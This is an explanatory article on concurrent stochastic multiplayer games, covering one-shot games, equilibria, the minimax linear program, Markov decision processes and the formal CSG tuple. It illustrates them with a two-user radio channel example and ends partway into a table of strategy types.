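# Concurrent stochastic multiplayer games: definition, strategies, and how they differ from Markov decision processes

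## What are one-shot games and Markov decision processes?

A concurrent stochastic game (CSG) is a mathematical model of several players who repeatedly act at the same time in an environment that changes partly by chance. At every step, the game is in one of finitely many states. Each player chooses an action without knowing what the others are choosing, and the combined actions determine the probabilities of the next state. Game theorists have studied such games since the 1950s. Computer scientists now also use them to check the design of systems whose parts act simultaneously and may have conflicting goals. *Automatic Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Systems* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, 2020) applies them to areas including robot navigation, computer security and communication networks.

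A CSG in which the players choose only once is a one-shot game, and a CSG with only one player is a Markov decision process (MDP). Much of the theory of CSGs consists of fitting one-shot games into MDPs, so it helps to understand both before the general definition.

Both models use probability distributions. A probability distribution over a finite set $X$ assigns each element of $X$ a number between 0 and 1, and these numbers add up to 1. The set of all such distributions is written $\mathrm{Dist}(X)$. A fair coin toss has the distribution $(1/2, 1/2)$ over heads and tails.

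### One-shot games

A one-shot game (also called a normal form game) consists of players $1, \dots, n$ and, for each player $i$, a finite set $A_i$ of actions and a utility function $u_i$. All players choose their actions at the same time, forming a joint action $(a_1, \dots, a_n)$. Player $i$ then receives utility $u_i(a_1, \dots, a_n)$, which depends on every player's action.

A player may also leave the choice to chance. A mixed strategy for player $i$ is a distribution $\sigma_i \in \mathrm{Dist}(A_i)$, and it is pure if it puts all its probability on one action. A strategy profile $\sigma = (\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_n)$ has one strategy for each player, and the expected utility of player $i$ under it is

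$$u_i(\sigma) = \sum_{(a_1,\dots,a_n)} u_i(a_1,\dots,a_n)\,\sigma_1(a_1)\cdots\sigma_n(a_n).$$

The probabilities multiply because the players randomise independently. Garrido-Merchán (2026) works through the sum for the prisoner's dilemma in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*. In this game, two players each cooperate (C) or defect (D). Each cell below lists the row player's utility first.

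| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **D** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the row player cooperates with probability 0.5 and the column player with probability 0.25. The four cells, read row by row, then have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375. The row player's utilities in these cells are 3, 0, 5 and 1, so the row player's expected utility is 0.375 + 0 + 0.625 + 0.375 = 1.375. The column player's expected utility, calculated the same way, is 2.625.

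The usual prediction for such a game is a Nash equilibrium. A strategy is a best response to the other players' strategies if no other strategy earns its player more against them. A profile is a Nash equilibrium if every strategy in it is a best response to the rest, so no player gains by changing strategy alone. This makes an equilibrium stable, but its outcome may not be good for any player. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Both players therefore defect in the only equilibrium and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both cooperated.

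A game can have more than one equilibrium. In the stag hunt, two hunters each get 4 if both hunt the stag. A hunter who hunts a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and a hunter who hunts the stag alone gets 1. Both hunting the stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hares.

### Matching pennies

Some games have no equilibrium in pure strategies. The smallest standard example is matching pennies, in which two players each show heads (H) or tails (T). Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ.

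| | H | T |
|---|---|---|
| **H** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |
| **T** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |

At (H, H), player 2 gains by switching to tails, which leads to (H, T). Player 1 then gains by switching to tails, player 2 by switching back to heads, and player 1 by switching back to heads, which returns them to (H, H). So in every cell, one player gains by switching.

Now let player 2 show heads with probability $q$. Player 1 expects $q - (1-q) = 2q - 1$ from heads and $1 - 2q$ from tails. If $q$ were above one half in an equilibrium, player 1 would always show heads. Player 2 would then always show tails, making $q$ equal to 0, which is a contradiction. The same reasoning rules out any $q$ below one half, so $q$ must be one half, and by symmetry player 1 must also show heads with probability one half. With these strategies, heads and tails both give each player an expected payoff of 0, so neither player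 gains by changing strategy, and this is the game's only equilibrium.

Players must mix even though each of them is indifferent between the two actions. A player who favoured heads would lose nothing against an opponent who plays heads and tails with equal probability, but the opponent could then change strategy to exploit that bias.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite one-shot game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. As Garrido-Merchán recounts, the proof uses a map that sends each strategy profile to the set of profiles of best responses to it. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some profile belongs to its own set of best responses, and such a profile is an equilibrium by definition. The proof does not provide a quick way to find an equilibrium.

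### The minimax theorem and its linear program

Matching pennies is zero-sum, meaning that whatever one player wins, the other loses. A single matrix $Z$ is enough to describe a two-player zero-sum game. Its entry $z_{ij}$ is player 1's utility when player 1 picks row $i$ and player 2 picks column $j$. Player 1 tries to maximize this utility, and player 2 tries to minimize it. For such matrix games, we can ask not only which strategies are stable but also how much utility player 1 can guarantee, whatever player 2 does.

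With pure strategies the answer is disappointing. In matching pennies, player 1 can be sure of no more than −1, since any fixed side of the coin might meet its opposite. Player 2, for the same reason, can be sure only of holding player 1 to +1. Mixing closes this gap completely, and it does so in every matrix game. That is the minimax theorem, which goes back to John von Neumann. For every matrix game there is a number $v^*$, the value of the game, such that player 1 has a strategy with expected utility at least $v^*$ against anything player 2 does, and player 2 has a strategy that holds player 1 to at most $v^*$ against anything player 1 does. In symbols, with $x$ and $y$ for the mixed strategies of players 1 and 2,

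$$\max_x \min_y \sum_{i,j} x_i z_{ij} y_j \;=\; \min_y \max_x \sum_{i,j} x_i z_{ij} y_j \;=\; v^*.$$

Finding the value is a linear program, that is, a problem of maximising or minimising a linear expression under linear constraints. Kwiatkowska and colleagues set it out as follows for a matrix with $l$ rows and $m$ columns. Maximise $v$ subject to

$$x_1 z_{1j} + \dots + x_l z_{lj} \ge v \ \text{ for every column } j, \qquad x_1 + \dots + x_l = 1, \qquad x_i \ge 0.$$

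Each constraint in the first group requires player 1's mix to earn at least $v$ against one particular column. Checking each column is enough because player 1's payoff against a mixed strategy is a weighted average of the payoffs against the columns, so it is at least $v$ if they all are. For matching pennies, the constraints are $x_1 - x_2 \ge v$ and $x_2 - x_1 \ge v$. Adding them gives $0 \ge 2v$, so $v$ cannot exceed 0, and $x_1 = x_2 = 1/2$ achieves $v = 0$. For rock-paper-scissors, adding the three constraints gives $0 \ge 3v$, and the optimal mix plays each move with probability $1/3$.

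Player 2's side of the problem is a second linear program: minimise $v$ subject to

$$y_1 z_{i1} + \dots + y_m z_{im} \le v \ \text{ for every row } i, \qquad y_1 + \dots + y_m = 1, \qquad y_j \ge 0.$$

The optimal value of the first program cannot exceed that of the second. If $x$ guarantees player 1 at least $v$ and $y$ holds player 1 to at most $w$, then playing $x$ against $y$ gives an expected payoff between $v$ and $w$, so $v \le w$. The two programs are duals of each other, so their optimal values are equal by the duality theorem of linear programming. This proves the minimax theorem and gives a practical way to solve the game, since computers solve linear programs quickly.

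### Markov chains

A one-shot game ends as soon as the players have chosen their actions. A CSG combines such games with a process that continues over time. The simplest process of this kind is a Markov chain, which involves no choices. It has a finite set of states and, for each state $s$, a probability distribution over the next state. This distribution depends only on $s$, not on how the chain reached it.

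Take a corridor of three cells, left (L), middle (M) and right (R). At each step a walker tries to move one cell to the right. The move succeeds with probability 0.8, and with probability 0.2 the walker slips and stays put. R is an absorbing state, which means that the walker never leaves it. Written as a matrix $P$, with a row for the current cell and a column for the next, the chain is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0.2 & 0.8 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 & 0.8 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

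Multiplying the matrix by itself gives the probabilities over several steps. Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* proves by induction that the chance of going from state $s$ to state $s'$ in exactly $t$ steps is the corresponding entry of $P^t$. In the corridor, the walker who starts at L is at R after two steps with probability $0.8 \cdot 0.8 = 0.64$, and after three steps with probability 0.896.

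### Markov decision processes

An MDP is a Markov chain with a decision-maker in it. Its parts are:

- a finite set $S$ of states
- for each state $s$, a finite set $A(s)$ of available actions
- for each state $s$ and action $a$, a distribution $P(\cdot \mid s, a)$ over the next state
- for each state $s$ and action $a$, a reward $r(s, a)$
- a discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1.

Some definitions add a distribution for the first state. Garrido-Merchán uses a version of the corridor in which the walker chooses at each step whether to try to go left or right. A step into R earns a reward of 1, all other steps earn nothing, and $\gamma$ is 0.9.

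The decision-maker follows a policy. In its most general form, a policy gives a distribution over the available actions for every finite history, that is, for every record of the states visited and the actions taken so far. A memoryless policy (also called stationary) looks only at the current state, and a pure policy never randomises. Once the policy and the starting state are in place, every later event has a definite probability, and the decision-maker wants to maximise the expected discounted sum

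$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s_0,a_0) + \gamma\, r(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 r(s_2,a_2) + \cdots \right].$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Discounting also keeps the infinite sum finite: if no reward exceeds $K$ in size, the sum cannot exceed $K/(1-\gamma)$. (Neyman multiplies the whole sum by one minus the discount factor, which puts it on the scale of a single reward. This changes the numbers but not which policy is best.)

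Write $V^*(s)$ for the most that any policy can collect on average from state $s$. Bellman's optimality equation ties these numbers together:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} \left[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s' \in S} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V^*(s') \right].$$

The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the largest sum of expected immediate reward and discounted expected future value that any action in $s$ can achieve. In the corridor, $V^*(R) = 0$ because the walk ends there. From M, going right earns an average immediate reward of 0.8 and leaves the walker at M with probability 0.2, so $V^*(M) = 0.8 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 \cdot V^*(M)$, which gives $V^*(M) = 0.8/0.82 \approx 0.976$. Similarly, $V^*(L) \approx 0.857$. Going left from M and playing optimally afterwards would be worth only about 0.79, so the walker should always go right.

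The best policy in this example is pure and memoryless. Every discounted MDP with finitely many states and actions has a pure, memoryless policy that is optimal from every starting state. Neyman credits this result to David Blackwell and proves it.

The first stage shows that Bellman's equation has exactly one solution. Let $V$ be any list of numbers, one for each state, and let $TV$ be the list that the right-hand side of the equation produces from $V$. Adding $c$ to every entry of $V$ adds $\gamma c$ to every entry of $TV$, and raising entries of $V$ never lowers an entry of $TV$. So if two lists differ by at most $d$ in every state, applying $T$ to both gives lists that differ by at most $\gamma d$. Since $\gamma < 1$, applying $T$ repeatedly brings every starting list to the same limit $w$, the only list that $T$ leaves unchanged. This also gives a way to compute $w$. In the corridor,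 starting from all zeros, the entry for M takes the values 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970 and converges to 0.976.

The second stage turns $w$ into a policy: in each state, pick one action that attains the maximum, and always play it there. Under this policy $w(s)$ equals the reward now plus $\gamma$ times the expected $w$ of the next state. Substituting this equation into itself $k$ times gives

$$w(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\right] + \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}\left[w(s_k)\right].$$

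The last term vanishes as $k$ grows, so the policy collects exactly $w(s_0)$. Any other policy, even one that uses memory or randomises, satisfies the same relation with "at least" in place of "equals", because its actions may not attain the maximum. It therefore collects at most $w(s_0)$, so $w = V^*$.

Randomising cannot help a player who is the only one choosing, because the expected payoff of a mix of actions is an average of their separate payoffs, and an average is never larger than the largest of them. This argument does not give a pure equilibrium in matching pennies, because the payoff of each action depends on an opponent who is also choosing.

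### Shapley's model and its names

Lloyd Shapley's *Stochastic Games* (1953) put a matrix game into every state of a process that moves by chance. As Kalogiannis describes it in *Shapley's Stochastic Games* (2021), there are finitely many states, each with its own matrix. When the players choose row $i$ and column $j$ in state $k$, player 2 pays player 1 the amount in that cell. The game then either stops, with probability $s^k_{ij}$, or continues in the same state or another one, with probabilities that also depend on $k$, $i$ and $j$.

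Shapley required every stopping probability to be positive. If the smallest is $s$ and no payment exceeds $M$ in size, the expected total is at most $M + (1-s)M + (1-s)^2M + \cdots = M/s$, so it stays finite. When the stopping probability is $s$ everywhere, the game lasts another $t$ steps with probability $(1-s)^t$, so stopping has the same effect on the expected total as a discount factor of $\gamma = 1-s$.

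One-shot games and Markov decision processes (MDPs) are both special cases of stochastic games. If the game is certain to stop after the first move, it is a matrix game. If player 2 has only one action in every position, player 1 faces only chance, and the game is an MDP. Gujar's lecture slides, *Stochastic Games*, list this case as a "dynamic programming model". Shapley proved that every stochastic game of this kind has a value and that both players have optimal memoryless strategies. Solan and Vieille (2015), in *Stochastic games*, describe the model as the first general dynamic model of a game.

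The model has since been given other names. Shapley called it a "stochastic game", which is still the usual term in game theory. The entry *Stochastic game* in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics reserves "Shapley games" for the original two-player, zero-sum kind that is sure to end. Its references include a 1977 survey titled "Markov games", a name that is also common in machine learning. "Concurrent" comes from computer science, where much of the work deals with turn-based games, in which only one player has a choice in each state. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games*, for example, treats turn-based games as a subclass of concurrent games, and MDPs as a smaller subclass still. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use the name "concurrent stochastic multi-player games" and shorten it to CSGs.

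## What is a concurrent stochastic multiplayer game made of?

Shapley's game has two players, one of whom pays the other after every move. Kwiatkowska and colleagues use a broader definition, with any finite number of players and no built-in payments. In their 2020 paper, a CSG is a tuple (an ordered list) of eight parts:

$$G = (N, S, \bar{S}, A, \Delta, \delta, AP, L).$$

### The eight parts

- $N = \{1, \dots, n\}$ is a finite set of players.
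- $S$ is a finite set of states.
- $\bar{S} \subseteq S$ is the set of initial states, in which play can start.
- $A = (A_1 \cup \{\bot\}) \times \dots \times (A_n \cup \{\bot\})$ is the set of joint actions. Here $A_i$ is the finite set of player $i$'s actions, and $\bot$ is the idle action, a placeholder for a player who has nothing to choose.
- $\Delta$ is the action assignment function. For each state $s$, the set $\Delta(s)$ contains all the actions, of all the players, that are available in $s$.
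- $\delta : S \times A \to \mathrm{Dist}(S)$ is the transition function. For each state and joint action, it gives a probability distribution over the next state.
- $AP$ is a set of atomic propositions, which are simple statements that are true in some states and false in others, such as "user 1 has sent a message".
- $L$ is the labelling function. For each state $s$, the set $L(s)$ contains the atomic propositions that are true in $s$.

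Play in a state $s$ goes as follows. The actions available to player $i$ are

$$A_i(s) = \begin{cases} \Delta(s) \cap A_i & \text{if this set is not empty,} \\ \{\bot\} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The players choose simultaneously from these sets, and their choices form a joint action $a = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$. The next state is $s'$ with probability $\delta(s, a)(s')$, and play continues from $s'$ in the same way forever. To model a process that ends, one adds an absorbing state.

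The idle action ensures that every joint action has exactly $n$ entries, even in states where some players have no actions available. A player who has any action available must take one, so a modeller who wants to let players do nothing has to add an ordinary action for it, such as "wait". It also helps to give different players' actions different names. Since $\Delta(s)$ is a single set for all players, an action $t$ shared by two players would be available to both or neither in each state.

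Formally, $\delta$ must assign a distribution even to joint actions that are unavailable in $s$, although these distributions never affect play. *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) leaves $\delta$ undefined for those joint actions.

As in an MDP, the state must include anything about the past that affects what can happen next. For example, if the rules change after ten steps, the state must include a step counter.

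### Two users and one radio channel

*Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games* (2015) describes a wireless channel that several users share. In each time slot, a user either transmits or waits. Every attempt uses energy, and if two users transmit in the same slot, they interfere and both attempts fail. Kwiatkowska and colleagues turn this into a CSG by letting simultaneous transmissions succeed with probability $q$.

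In this version, two users each have one message and enough energy for one transmission. Transmitting uses up that energy even if the message doesn't get through. A user who transmits alone always succeeds. If both transmit at the same time, both messages get through with probability $q$, and neither does with probability $1-q$.

The players are the two users, $N = \{1, 2\}$, and their actions are $A_1 = \{t_1, w_1\}$ and $A_2 = \{t_2, w_2\}$, where $t$ means "transmit" and $w$ means "wait". Each user is ready (R), with a message and the energy to send it, has delivered the message (D), or has failed (F) and has no energy left. The states are RR, DR, RD, DD and FF, with user 1's condition written first. The other four combinations never occur because the users can only fail together. Play starts in RR, so $\bar{S} = \{\mathrm{RR}\}$.

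A user who still has energy can transmit or wait, and a user without energy can only wait. This gives

$$\Delta(\mathrm{RR}) = \{t_1, w_1, t_2, w_2\}, \quad \Delta(\mathrm{DR}) = \{w_1, t_2, w_2\}, \quad \Delta(\mathrm{RD}) = \{t_1, w_1, w_2\},$$

and $\Delta(\mathrm{DD}) = \Delta(\mathrm{FF}) = \{w_1, w_2\}$. The transition function, for all the joint actions that the users can actually take, is:

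| State | Joint action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| RR | $(w_1, w_2)$ | RR |
| RR | $(t_1, w_2)$ | DR |
| RR | $(w_1, t_2)$ | RD |
| RR | $(t_1, t_2)$ | DD with probability $q$, FF with probability $1-q$ |
| DR | $(w_1, w_2)$ | DR |
| DR | $(w_1, t_2)$ | DD |
| RD | $(w_1, w_2)$ | RD |
| RD | $(t_1, w_2)$ | DD |
| DD | $(w_1, w_2)$ | DD |
| FF | $(w_1, w_2)$ | FF |

(The diagram in the 2020 paper shows DD twice. Both copies have the same label and only lead back to themselves, so one is enough.)

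Only one row of the table involves chance, and setting $q = 0$ in that row gives the original game, in which simultaneous transmissions always fail. The table also shows why the state must include energy. No message has been delivered in either RR or FF, but the users can still try to transmit in RR and cannot in FF. A model that recorded only delivered messages would merge these two states, and the next state would then depend on whether a collision had happened earlier.

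The labels use the atomic propositions $\mathit{sent}_1$, $\mathit{sent}_2$, $\mathit{energy}_1$ and $\mathit{energy}_2$, with $L(\mathrm{RR}) = \{\mathit{energy}_1, \mathit{energy}_2\}$, $L(\mathrm{DR}) = \{\mathit{sent}_1, \mathit{energy}_2\}$, $L(\mathrm{RD}) = \{\mathit{energy}_1, \mathit{sent}_2\}$, $L(\mathrm{DD}) = \{\mathit{sent}_1, \mathit{sent}_2\}$ and $L(\mathrm{FF}) = \emptyset$. *Equilibria-based Probabilistic Model Checking for Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, records the same two facts about each user in an earlier version of the example. The labels let logical formulas refer to states by what is true in them, and they do not affect play.

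If $\Delta(\mathrm{DR})$ did not contain $w_1$, user 1 would have no action in $\mathrm{DR}$ and would be assigned the idle action $\bot$. The joint action $(w_1, t_2)$ would become $(\bot, t_2)$, and play would otherwise be the same.

The tuple does not specify what the users want, and Kwiatkowska and colleagues show how much their objectives matter. Suppose each user wants to maximise the probability of delivering their own message. One equilibrium is for user 1 to wait until user 2 has transmitted and then transmit. Another is the same arrangement with the roles swapped. In either case, both messages get through with certainty.

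Now suppose that each user instead wants to be among the first to deliver, where a tie counts as first for both. If only one user transmits, that user is certain to be first and the other is certain to come second. If both transmit, each succeeds with probability $q$. So both transmit immediately. When $q$ is below one half, their success probabilities add up to less than 1, whereas they would add up to exactly 1 if one user let the other go first.

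### Reward structures

A reward structure adds numbers to a CSG. It is a pair $r = (r_A, r_S)$, in which $r_A(s, a)$ is the reward for taking joint action $a$ in state $s$, and $r_S(s)$ is the reward for being in $s$. If play goes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots$ with joint actions $a_0, a_1, \dots$, the reward collected over $k$ steps is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{k-1} \bigl( r_A(s_t, a_t) + r_S(s_t) \bigr).$$

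The state reached by the last step does not count, because no one has acted in it yet.

To measure energy use in the channel game, we can set $r_A(s, a)$ to the number of users who transmit in $a$, and $r_S$ to 0. To measure delay, we can set $r_S$ to 1 in RR, DR and RD, where someone still has energy, and all other rewards to 0. Suppose both users wait, then user 1 transmits, then user 2 transmits. The first three states are RR, RR and DR, so the users have used 2 units of energy and 3 slots. If both transmit in the first slot, they use 2 units of energy but only 1 slot, whether or not the messages get through.

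A game can have several reward structures. Each player may care about a different one, or all may care about the same one, and a player may want to minimise a total, such as energy use, instead of maximising it. Rewards can be negative, although Kwiatkowska and colleagues later restrict them so that their algorithms give correct answers.

Rewards of this form cannot depend on the next state. This matters if we want to count delivered messages, since $(t_1, t_2)$ in RR delivers either two or none. The usual remedy is to average. The expected number of deliveries is $2q$, so $r_A(\mathrm{RR}, (t_1, t_2)) = 2q$ gives the right expected total. More generally, a reward $R(s, a, s')$ that depends on the next state can be replaced by

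$$r_A(s, a) = \sum_{s' \in S} \delta(s, a)(s')\, R(s, a, s')$$

without changing any expected sum of rewards. The replacement does lose the spread: with $q = 1/2$, an even chance of two messages or none looks the same as one message for certain.

### What the players observe

Before each choice, every player knows the current state and the full history of earlier states and joint actions. If both users wait in the first slot of the channel game, each knows in the second slot that the other waited.

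Players choose without seeing each other's current choices. Once everyone has chosen, they see which actions the others took, but not the probabilities behind those actions. If user 1 tosses a coin to decide whether to transmit, user 2 learns afterwards whether user 1 transmitted, but not that user 1 tossed a coin.

"Concurrent" means that each user decides without knowing the others' current decisions, even if they decide at different times. User 1 could decide a minute before user 2, and the game would be the same as long as user 2 did not learn of that decision before making their own.

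CSGs as defined here make the strong assumption that players fully know the state and the past. A real radio user, for example, may not know whether another user has energy left. In the partially observable stochastic games that Garrido-Merchán also covers, each player receives only private observations, which may not fully reveal the state.

### Special cases

Several familiar models are CSGs in which some players, states or random events are missing. A player has a real choice in a state if the player has at least two available actions there. A player with only one available action is effectively idle.

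**Turn-based games.** A CSG is turn-based if at most one player has a real choice in each state. Chess is an example, with the side to move as part of the state. *PRISM-games* (Kwiatkowska, Parker and Wiltsche, 2017) defines these games directly by dividing the states among the players and letting the owner of each state choose the action there. Such a game can be written as a CSG in which only the owner's actions are available in each state and the other players are idle.

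RR is the only state that keeps the channel game from being turn-based. In every other state, at most one user has a real choice. Splitting RR into steps, so that user 1 decides first and the decision becomes part of the state before user 2 decides, would make the game turn-based. It would also make it a different game, because user 2 would know when user 1 had chosen to transmit and could always avoid the collision.

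Modellers have sometimes accepted that drawback. The 2017 paper describes PRISM-games, a software tool that at the time handled only turn-based games. In the paper's example, three robots move around a grid of six cells, and a scheduler in the model makes them move one after another.

**Markov decision processes.** The published condition for this case in the 2020 paper is easy to misread. It asks for precisely one player who has a non-idle action in all states. Consider a game with two states, where the players play matching pennies in one and only player 1 has actions in the other. Player 1 is the only player with non-idle actions in all states, so the condition seems to hold, yet matching pennies is no MDP. The intended meaning is that the same single player does all the choosing:

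$$\text{there is a player } i \text{ such that } |A_j(s)| = 1 \text{ for every state } s \text{ and every player } j \neq i.$$

In a turn-based game, the player who has a choice can change from state to state, whereas in an MDP it is always the same player. Kwiatkowska and colleagues' paper on PRISM-games describes an MDP as a game in which all but one player have just one choice in all of their states.

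A game is a **Markov chain** if no player has a real choice in any state, so that chance alone determines the next state. Henzinger and Thejaswini (2026), in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games*, call this a game with zero players. The channel game becomes a Markov chain if the users must transmit whenever they have energy. It then goes from RR to DD with probability $q$ and to FF with probability $1-q$, and stays in whichever state it reaches.

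If a game has only one state, every joint action leads back to it, so the players repeat the same one-shot game. The transition function is then trivial, and joint actions differ only in the rewards they give.

The number of states a repeated game needs can depend on what the modeller wants to record. *Automated Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, by Kwiatkowska, Norman and colleagues, models repeated rock-paper-scissors with four states. The players make their moves in the first state, and the other three are labelled "player 1 wins", "player 2 wins" and "draw". From each of these three, both players take an action that starts the next round. Labels belong to states, so an outcome can have a label only if it has its own state. One state would have been enough to keep score, using rewards on joint actions.

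In a **deterministic game**, each joint action leads to one next state with probability 1, though the players may still randomise their actions. The channel game is deterministic if $q$ is 0 or 1.

### Other definitions

The terms "concurrent stochastic game" and "stochastic game" do not always refer to the same tuple. Most of the differences are for convenience, but some change which situations the model can describe.

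*The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) studies games with two players and directly opposed goals. Its tuple is $(S, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{B}, \delta)$, where $\mathcal{A}$ and $\mathcal{B}$ are the players' action sets. The tuple has no labels or initial states, and every action is available in every state. Making every action available is harmless because an action that should be unavailable can be given the same effect as an available one. In the channel game, $t_1$ in DR would have the same effect as $w_1$, and the table would grow from 10 rows to 20.

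The restriction to opposed goals matters more, because two ordinary users of a channel can both succeed, and no zero-sum objective captures what each of them wants. The restriction would suit a channel on which player 2 is a jammer trying to stop player 1's message.

Garrido-Merchán includes the players' goals in the definition of the game. The tuple contains a reward function for each player, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a probability distribution over the first state, but no labels and no rule for which actions are available. This definition is close to the usual one for an MDP, and it fixes the objective as a discounted sum of rewards.

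Discounting can change which action is best in the channel game. Suppose a user gets a reward of 1 for delivering a message, and the other user is about to transmit. Transmitting now is worth $q$, and waiting one slot before transmitting is worth $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $q = 0.95$, the user should risk the collision, but it would be better to wait if there were no discounting. A goal such as "deliver the message eventually, no matter when" does not fit this tuple, because $\gamma$ has to be below 1.

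In Henzinger and Thejaswini's definition, the players receive payoffs only when the game reaches a terminal state, where it stops. The payoffs don't depend on how the game got there, and if it never reaches a terminal state, every player receives 0. The channel game fits this definition if each user receives 1 at DD and 0 at FF.

The contest to deliver first needs more than a single DD state, because play can reach DD through DR, through RD or directly from RR, and the payoffs depend on the route. Splitting DD into three terminal states with the payoffs $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(1, 1)$ solves this. But no finite number of terminal states can penalize the users for every slot of delay, since the delay has no upper limit.

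The meaning of $\Delta$ also varies between papers. In the definition at the start of this section, it gives the available actions. Henzinger and Thejaswini use it for the transition function, and Asadi and Chatterjee write $\Delta(X)$ for the set of distributions over $X$.

All of these definitions assume that the transition probabilities are known exactly, but in practice they are often estimates. He and Parker therefore replace each probability with an interval, such as 0.6 to 0.8 for $q$, and look for guarantees that hold for the worst values within the intervals. An interval may start at 0 only if the transition is impossible, so the possible transitions are always known and only their probabilities are uncertain.

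### The size of the transition table

A CSG can be short to describe and still have an enormous transition table. Suppose there are $n$ players and each has $m$ actions available in every state. Then there are $m^n$ joint actions per state, and $\delta$ must give a distribution over $|S|$ next states for each of them. The number of entries is

$$|S| \cdot m^n \cdot |S| = |S|^2\, m^n.$$

The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of players. With two actions each, 10 players have 1,024 joint actions in a state, 20 players have about a million, and 30 players have about a billion. A reward function on joint actions therefore also grows exponentially, even if the number of states stays the same. It has $|S| \cdot m^n$ entries for $n$ players with $m$ actions each.

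Taken literally, the formal definition gives an even higher count, because the idle action adds one to each player's set. The channel game then has $3 \cdot 3 = 9$ joint actions in each of the 5 states, so 45 distributions with 225 entries in total. Only 10 of these distributions belong to joint actions that the users can take, and they contain 11 nonzero entries in total if $q$ is strictly between 0 and 1. A computer can leave out the rest, but the count still grows exponentially with the number of players who have a choice at the same time.

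The number of distributions needed for each state depends on how many players have a real choice there. Henzinger and Thejaswini note that if this number is never more than some constant $c$, each state needs at most $m^c$ distributions, where $m$ is the maximum number of actions per player, however many players there are in total. In a turn-based game $c$ is 1, which is enough to make the model much smaller. With 20 players and two actions each, it needs only two distributions per state instead of about a million.

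The number of states often grows with the number of players too. If each of $n$ radio users can be ready, successful, or out of energy before succeeding, there are up to $3^n$ combinations.

With software tools, a modeller can describe a game in a short program instead of a table. The website of PRISM, the model checker that PRISM-games extends, has such a program for a more general version of the channel game. In this version, users can have more energy and a lone transmission can also fail. The program describes each user separately and has one line for each combination in which someone transmits: user 1 alone, user 2 alone, or both.

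Three users give seven such combinations, and $n$ users give $2^n - 1$. PRISM's program for three users has a separate line for each of the three cases with a single transmitter, even though all three have the same success probability. Since only the number of transmitters matters, $n$ probabilities would be enough to describe the channel.

An algorithm's time complexity depends on how we measure the size of the game. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the explicit table may still take time exponential in the number of players, because it has to read the whole table, which can grow exponentially as players are added.

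## What is a strategy, and how do strategies determine play?

The transition function of a CSG gives the probability of each possible next state once the players have chosen a joint action. To calculate the probability of a whole course of play, we also need each player's strategy, which is the rule the player uses to choose actions. A strategy may depend on everything that has happened so far, so we define records of play first.

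### Paths

An infinite path, or play, is an endless sequence of states and joint actions

$$s_0 \xrightarrow{a_0} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_2 \xrightarrow{a_2} \cdots$$

in which every joint action $a_t$ is available in $s_t$ and leads to $s_{t+1}$ with positive probability. A finite path, or history, is the part of such a sequence from $s_0$ up to some later state. Its length is the number of joint actions in it, and $\mathrm{last}(\pi)$ is the state in which the history $\pi$ ends. A single state is a history of length 0, which is all the players have to go on before their first choice.

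In the channel game, if both users wait and then only user 1 transmits, the history is

$$\mathrm{RR} \xrightarrow{(w_1, w_2)} \mathrm{RR} \xrightarrow{(t_1, w_2)} \mathrm{DR}.$$

Some papers, such as *Randomise Alone, Reach as a Team* (Brice, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026), define a history as a sequence of states, without the actions. In the channel game this makes no difference, because the states show what the users did. But if two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma in a game with a single state, a history without actions shows only how many rounds have been played, so neither player can respond to a defection.

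### Strategies

A strategy for player $i$ is a function $\sigma_i$ that assigns to every history a distribution over the actions available to player $i$ at its end. If $\mathit{FPaths}$ is the set of all histories, then

$$\sigma_i : \mathit{FPaths} \to \mathrm{Dist}(A_i \cup \{\bot\}), \qquad \sigma_i(\pi)(a) = 0 \ \text{ unless } a \in A_i(\mathrm{last}(\pi)).$$

A strategy can contain a lot of information even in a small game. The channel game stays in RR only while both users wait, so there is one history ending in RR for each number of slots they have waited. User 1's strategy therefore needs an infinite list of probabilities $p_0, p_1, p_2, \dots$, where $p_k$ is the probability of transmitting after $k$ slots of waiting. In RD, the probability can depend on both how long the users stayed in RR and how long ago user 2 transmitted.

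A strategy also assigns distributions to histories that it makes impossible. If user 1 always transmits in the first slot, the strategy must still include a distribution for the history in which both users waited in that slot. Changing this distribution has no effect on play from RR. Main and Randour (2022), in *Different strokes in randomised strategies*, call two strategies outcome-equivalent if they lead to the same probabilities against every opposing strategy from every starting state. They prove that in turn-based games, two strategies are outcome-equivalent exactly when they agree on every history that can occur under one of them.

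### Memory and randomness

"Memoryless" and "pure" mean the same for strategies as for policies. A strategy $\sigma_i$ is memoryless if $\sigma_i(\pi) = \sigma_i(\pi')$ whenever $\mathrm{last}(\pi) = \mathrm{last}(\pi')$. Whether a strategy uses memory is independent of whether it randomizes, and the channel game has examples of all four combinations. The strategies below are for user 1 and apply while user 1 has energy.

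| | Pure | Randomised |
|---|---|---|
| **Memoryless** | Wait in RR and transmit in RD. | Transmit with probability 1/2 in every slot. |
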